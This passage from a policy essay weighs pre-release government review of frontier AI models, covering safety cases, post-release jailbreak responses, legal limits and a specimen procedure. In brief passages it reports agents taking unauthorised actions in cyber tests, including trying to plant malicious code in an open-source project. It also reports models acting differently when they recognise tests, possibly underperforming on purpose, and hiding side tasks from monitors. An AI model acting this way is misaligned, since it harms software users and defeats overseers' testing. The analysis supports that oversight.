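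Developers can also refuse access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment, which may explain the refusal. Still, a developer that can choose who tests its models can avoid testers that found problems last time. UK AISI could test the model later, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

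### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but some models can sometimes tell the difference. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment from Anthropic's system card in which researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results hardly changed. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the model might be more likely to assist misuse in deployment than the evaluations suggested.

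It also offered a more reassuring explanation. The model may spot misuse partly by suspecting that a request is artificial, and it would do the same with real criminals. thezvi thought it should be fairly easy to test which explanation is right. The suppression reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but had much less effect on awareness that the model did not put into words.

If Heron recognises every test, 300,000 failed attempts are as uninformative as 300 about what it does elsewhere. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by copying the form of ordinary customer requests, and can repeat the tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Separate classifiers are less affected because they screen requests and answers whatever the main model suspects. Test awareness most undermines findings that a model lacks an ability, since it might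 deliberately do badly, and findings about how it behaves when working alone. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### An argument instead of a pass mark

A pass mark covers only what its authors thought of. A safety case requires the developer to state the overall claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. For Heron, the main claim might be that public release will not noticeably increase serious cyberattacks. Northlight could support it with four others:

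1. Finding a jailbreak that unlocks exploit-writing takes a skilled team at least a month.
2. Northlight's monitoring will detect the use of such a jailbreak within a day.
3. Northlight can block it within another two days.
4. An attacker could do only limited damage in those three days.

Each claim needs its own evidence: red-teaming for the first, staged attacks on the monitoring system for the second, records of past repairs for the third, and an outside study of likely targets for the fourth. A reviewer who disagrees can point to the claim that fails. Doubt also accumulates across the claims. If the claims are independent and the reviewer is 90% sure of each, she can be only 66% sure that all four are true.

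Anthropic has published arguments of roughly this kind. Its 2025 report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3 starts with the threats, sets out the planned defences and test results, and ends with a judgement on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 argues that the risk of harm arising largely from the model's own actions is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had committed to writing such reports to avoid depending on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

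A safety case still depends on subjective judgment, because someone has to decide whether a "very low" risk is low enough. The developer also writes the case knowing the conclusion it wants, and a small testing office may struggle to notice a missing claim in a 200-page argument. For a company planning a launch, the outcome of a safety case review is much harder to predict than the outcome of a test with a numerical threshold.

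A rule could combine pass marks with a safety case. The pass marks would set the minimum for known dangers, such as no jailbreak at CJS-3 or above found in 20 working days of testing. The safety case would cover whatever the pass marks miss, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to go beyond its instructions. The Office would have to name any claim it rejects and say what evidence would change its mind, so that it couldn't use the safety case to block a release indefinitely.

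### Conditions after clearance

Clearance rests on evidence from one point in time, so it should come with conditions, the first of which is monitoring. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic acknowledged that the effectiveness of its safeguards could change and promised to keep checking whether the report's main points still held. Outsiders can help. Anthropic has opened a programme through which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes public tests by the startup Gray Swan, which found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, something a one-off test before launch could easily miss.

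A model should be re-tested after changes to its safeguards as well as to the model itself. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 restricted, and Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to block fewer harmless requests. Both changes may be good, but tests of the old classifiers are weak evidence about the new settings. A new method of attack should also prompt a re-test, even if the developer has changed nothing. After UK AISI's February breakthrough, for example, an office could have re-run its tests on every model it had already cleared.

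The last condition concerns withdrawal. CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak, starting with a patch and going on to broader repairs, access only for verified users and, at the extreme, an end to public access. Heron's clearance could fix those steps in advance, with the Office confirming each rating:

| Jailbreak found after release | What Northlight must do |
|---|---|
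| CJS-1 or CJS-2 | Fix it in the next regular update |
| CJS-3 | Tell the Office within a day and fix it within two weeks, or limit the affected functions to verified users |
| CJS-4 | Restrict the affected functions immediately, and the whole model if that is not enough, until the Office has tested a repair |

The deadlines are only illustrative, and the steps would work only for a hosted model. The steps give officials an option between doing nothing and shutting the model down completely. In June, officials could have asked Anthropic to send all coding requests to Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 already did with suspicious ones, while the company trained the new classifier. Programmers would have had a worse tool for just under three weeks, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

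## Legal safeguards and predictability for business

An office that could clear, restrict and withdraw models would have great power over companies like Northlight. Even if it had good evidence for delaying Heron's release and chose a sensible length of time, it could still act unlawfully or leave Northlight unable to plan. In Tech Policy Press, De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, from a "reservation of discretion", in which the outcome depends on relationships and too often on politics.

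### What the rule of law requires

The rule of law requires that officials restrict people only under rules those people could have read beforehand, and that someone independent can check whether the officials followed them. The table divides this into seven requirements and applies them to the Fable 5 order of 12 June. The notice period comes from the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), although officials say they had already spent nearly a day trying to persuade Anthropic.

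| Requirement | What it means for a delay | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A statute gives this official power over this kind of release | Export law, on a disputed reading |
| Published criteria | A developer can tell in advance which models are covered and what would clear them | None |
| Notice | The developer hears of the problem in time to answer or fix it | 90 minutes to comply |
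| Reasons | The decision states the evidence and the standard | A general risk, without specific details |
| Time limit | The restriction ends on a set date unless officials justify more | Until further notice |
| Equal treatment | Officials treat equally capable models alike | GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws, stayed on sale |
| Appeal | Someone else can overturn the decision in time to matter | An ordinary lawsuit |

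Commerce regularly sends companies private letters like this one, but usually about particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing a page or two of guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

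### When a delay restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government occasionally obtains a prior restraint, as it did in 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another publication printed similar information.

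*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a ban on publishing AI research would have to meet that test, while a system for approving models before release would face an easier one. Courts can accept a licensing scheme for speech if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have trouble meeting the requirement for prompt decisions because it sets no time limit on testing. The FRONTIER Act does better on deadlines and the burden of proof, but a developer would learn the criteria for lifting an order only when it received one.

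Mark and Scher say that a scheme that ignores the content of speech does not need these procedural safeguards, which is slightly too generous to the government. In the case they cite, about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court still required adequate standards and effective court review.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to AI models, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI output is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's parts differently. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein won a similar argument about the source code of his encryption program, although the ruling is not binding. Weights are probably not protected, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads and they work as instructions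 to a machine. On this view, putting weights online releases the least protected part of the model, even though it is the kind of release that looks most like publishing.

A model's answers are harder to classify. Mark and Scher think courts will protect them as the user's speech, but not as the model's own. They cite Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar who points out that Americans have a right to hear even foreign propagandists and the dead, because the right to free speech belongs partly to the listener. They also cite Peter Salib's article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. If Volokh's reasoning prevails, delaying a hosted model could restrict its users' rights even if its weights have no protection.

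The result may then depend on what the government tests. Courts have upheld restrictions on code that unlocks copy-protected DVDs and on files for making untraceable guns, because those rules targeted what the code did. A test of whether Heron can break into a browser similarly targets what the software does. A test of whether Heron answers questions about pathogens comes closer to regulating content, so the government would need to show a compelling interest and a narrow rule, which it probably could. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Courts would almost certainly strike down an American copy of China's tests for political content.

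Mark and Scher favour limits on dangerous AI, which is a reason to give their warnings more weight than their reassurances. They advise legislators to assume that courts will give models strong protection and to write the safeguards into the law from the start.

### Power from Congress, and review by courts

An agency also needs a statute that clearly authorises it to delay releases. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because Congress had not clearly authorised something so important to the economy. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can restrict frontier models in general. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration relied on for its AI order, is meant to secure supplies for national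 defence, not to restrict releases.

Export law is the government's best existing option. Rozenshtein called its use against Anthropic at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review found the legal basis novel and uncertain. The Review noted that the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, partly to protect free access to information. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which a related sanctions law does not let the president restrict.

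Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that the government would have lost in court. In March, legal commentators predicted that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic would fail its first court challenge, but it was still in force in June. Judges tend to defer more to the government when it cites national security.

Courts normally set aside arbitrary agency decisions, such as those that ignore an important part of the problem or rest on reasons that contradict the evidence. If a judge had applied this standard to Commerce's decision on Fable 5, Commerce would have had to explain why it took no action against GPT-5.5. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the actions Commerce takes under the Act from this kind of review. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed Commerce had exceeded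 its statutory powers, and the exemption helps explain why Legion made that argument.

Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for this field. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for a first White House review of an important rule, 30 to 60 for public comment, and up to 90 for a second review. Together these steps can take about eight months, not counting drafting. If the agency also wants to send the same questions to ten or more companies, it needs a separate approval, which they say takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, so a threshold could be out of date before it took effect.

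Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. A complete exemption would let officials change the rules overnight, which companies complained about in 2026. Congress could instead let a new threshold take effect immediately but expire after six months unless the agency had taken public comments by then. The new threshold should apply only to models that developers submit after the change.

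### De Mooy's test and a power with limits

De Mooy proposes judging any review by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
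5. What will the public learn, and when?

On the fourth question, she wants officials to give the developer their evidence, reasoning and standard in writing, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. On the fifth, she wants prompt notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what result. If officials stopped reporting, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

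She would also limit officials to five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, bounded delay pending more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision, tied to published standards. The GPT-5.6 preview was a limited deployment, so they would have had to explain on 26 June why they were limiting it. A model could not wait indefinitely without a decision, but De Mooy does not say how long a "bounded" delay could last, and an office could order one after another.

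The Center for American Progress wants any temporary power to restrict models to come with disclosure, access to the courts and potentially a congressional override. These conditions would apply whatever legal authority the government cites. That would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act, because an administration could avoid the Act by giving a reason other than catastrophic risk.

The congressional override is the weakest of the three safeguards. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has been able to reverse an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If the president did, two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to lift the restriction on one company's model. A restriction that lapses unless a court extends it would protect the developer much better.

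### The case for secrecy and discretion

Published criteria let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. They also cover only the dangers their drafters foresaw, whereas an official with discretion can act on a new danger the same day.

De Mooy replies that the criteria can be public while the tests stay classified. She points to encryption, where the government published key lengths but kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is only partly right, because key length was itself what worried the government, so a company that shortened its keys to avoid a licence had done what officials wanted. But a benchmark score is only a stand-in for an ability. If Northlight had the test programs, it could train Heron to fail on those without reducing its hacking ability.

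Keeping the test programs secret largely solves this problem. Suppose the law applies to models that can write working exploits for flaws in fully patched browsers that aren't publicly known, and only the Testing Office knows which flaws it uses in its tests. Northlight's easiest way to keep Heron below the threshold would then be to make it worse at writing exploits. Hostile governments would learn little from the published threshold, since they already know that browser exploits are dangerous.

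Northlight would lose some certainty because it could not run the real test, but a public practice test and a quick answer from the Office would restore most of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) likewise accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions of the White House framework, and asks for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details to be published.

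Officials sometimes need to act before anyone has written a rule, and keeping the tests secret does not solve that problem. A law should let them act without a rule for a few days.

### What unpredictability cost in 2026

Legion made the most dramatic claim of harm. It told the court that Fable 5 was integral to its platform, that it had a contractual right to use the model, and that each day without access eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. The claim of harm is hard to take at face value because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. But a larger customer could have the same problem with a model it had used for a year. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now depend on suppliers that the government can switch off without warning.

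Developers' uncertainty lasted much longer than the shutdown. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary as open questions. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, when the framework was finished, the White House would not say when companies would start using it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers would have to negotiate the terms protecting their intellectual property. Foreign developers could also face objections at home to handing a model to a US intelligence agency.

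Clearer rules may not come soon. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the president's AI task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

There is little evidence of harm to investors. Rozenshtein thought that a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry, but OpenAI was still raising money in November. Investors may have assumed that the government would not keep a leading company's product off the market for long. A start-up that depends on one model could not count on the same treatment.

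Christopher Padilla, an export official under George W. Bush, compared the 2026 approach with the AI rules the Biden administration had proposed. According to CyberScoop, he called the Biden rules "flawed and overly complex" but thought they were at least predictable. Companies can plan for the cost of a strict rule, but they cannot do so when officials decide each case separately.

The unpublished partner lists also put firms left off them at a disadvantage. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100. Suppose two security firms compete to scan hospitals' software, and only one is on the list. During the preview, that firm can find flaws its rival would miss, and the hospitals may sign contracts with it that outlast the preview. The rival cannot apply if nobody has published the criteria. Ropes & Gray warned of such a tiered system in June.

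Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. A secret list of partners could also protect incumbents, even without a new rule. Nobody seems to have measured how much business companies have gained or lost because of the lists. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing the selection criteria and the number of partners, even if they kept the names of power companies and hospitals secret.

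### A specimen procedure

The procedure below is an illustration, and a legislature could reasonably change its numbers. It assumes that Congress has given the Testing Office the necessary powers by law. The trigger starts with developers because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that a model's abilities now come partly from the software and computing power around it, which makes individual models a poor target. A trigger based only on developers would catch many harmless models, so the procedure adds a test.

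| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations runs a public practice test on each new model. Review applies above a published score, or if the Office gives written grounds for calling in a lower-scoring model. |
| 2. Early answer | A developer can ask during training whether its model is covered. The Office answers within five working days. |
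| 3. Start of the clock | The clock starts when the developer supplies working access, a version without safeguards, its test results and a safety case. The Office has three working days to name anything missing. |
| 4. Partners | Defenders who meet published criteria can use a hosted model from the day the clock starts. |
| 5. Review | The Office has 30 days. It can stop the clock once, if it finds a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above or the developer changes the model. After the repair or change, it has the remaining days or ten, whichever is longer. |
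| 6. Decision | The Office chooses one of De Mooy's five outcomes, gives the developer written reasons and publishes an unclassified summary the same day. |
| 7. Longest hold | A hold ends when the safeguards pass 20 working days of testing, when 90% of listed critical machines have the fixes, or after 17 weeks of partner access. The Office can add 30 days at a time if the safeguards still fall short and nobody can download a comparable model. |
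| 8. Silence | A hosted model may go on sale. Open weights stay blocked until the developer shows that a comparable model is already available. |
| 9. Appeal | A panel outside the Office decides within ten days, and a federal court within another 30. The government has to justify the restriction, and lawyers with security clearance can see the classified evidence. |
| 10. Reports | The Office publishes yearly figures and a log of every extension. The law expires after three years unless Congress renews it. |

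A separate emergency power covers models that are already public. A senior official can restrict one immediately on credible evidence that it gives users a dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere. The order must be in writing, name the threat, state what would end the restriction, and use the narrowest measure that would work. The Office must run the same test on comparable models, and the official must give any that fail the same treatment. The order expires after seven days. The official can renew it once, for seven more, if the Office's testers support the renewal in writing. After that, only a court can extend it.

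### The 2026 cases under the specimen

The table assumes the companies would have finished their models and safeguards on the same dates. For Fable 5, it assumes the June launch still happens and applies only the emergency power.

| Model | What happened | Under the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Partners from 7 April, public version on 9 June | Partners from 7 April, decision by 7 May, public version around 7 July |
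| Fable 5 | Off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July | Coding requests go to a weaker model from 12 June, until 19 June if the bypass is minor, or 26 June and possibly longer if it is serious |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved customers from 26 June, general availability on 9 July | General availability on 26 June if the clock started in late May, or as late as 26 July if it started with the preview |

The specimen would have been slower for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had suitable safeguards by 9 June, and four weeks of official testing would have delayed the public release until about 7 July. In return, outsiders would have had a published standard, applied by someone other than Anthropic. For example, the Office would have had to rate the jailbreak that UK AISI extended to longer tasks within days. But the extra weeks might have achieved little. CAISI later praised even the original safeguards, so official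 testers could well have cleared the version that Commerce shut down. If the safeguards had not been ready, the hold would have reached its 17-week limit on 4 August. The Office could then have extended it, because Z.ai did not release GLM-5.3's weights until later that month.

The benefit would have been largest for Fable 5. While Opus 4.8 handled coding requests, testers could have tried the bypass on harder targets and on GPT-5.5. If they had confirmed Anthropic's account, full service would have returned by 19 June, 12 days earlier than it did, and most users would never have lost access. Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, would have remained available throughout.

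The specimen could also have been less safe here. Rerouting only coding requests would have been risky before anyone knew the extent of the bypass. Fourteen days is long enough to test a reported bypass but may be too short to fix one. If the bypass had exposed Mythos-class abilities, the second order would have expired on 26 June, several days before Anthropic deployed its new classifier. A judge would have had to decide within days whether to extend the restriction, based on technical evidence that experts still disputed.

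Whether GPT-5.6 would have come out sooner or later under these rules depends on when the review period would have started. If OpenAI had supplied everything on the list when it began previewing the model to officials in late May, the Office would have had to decide by about 25 June, and users could have had the model 13 days earlier. If those previews were only briefings, a full review starting on 26 June could have lasted 17 days longer than the actual preview. Either way, the Office would have assessed Sol, Terra and Luna separately, and any version that fell below the threshold could have gone on sale immediately.

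The Office can meet these deadlines only if it has enough testers. In June, CAISI would have had to test Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at the same time on its small budget. Under the specimen, a hosted model goes on sale if the Office misses its deadline. If Congress set these deadlines without paying for more testers, dangerous models could reach the public without a proper examination.
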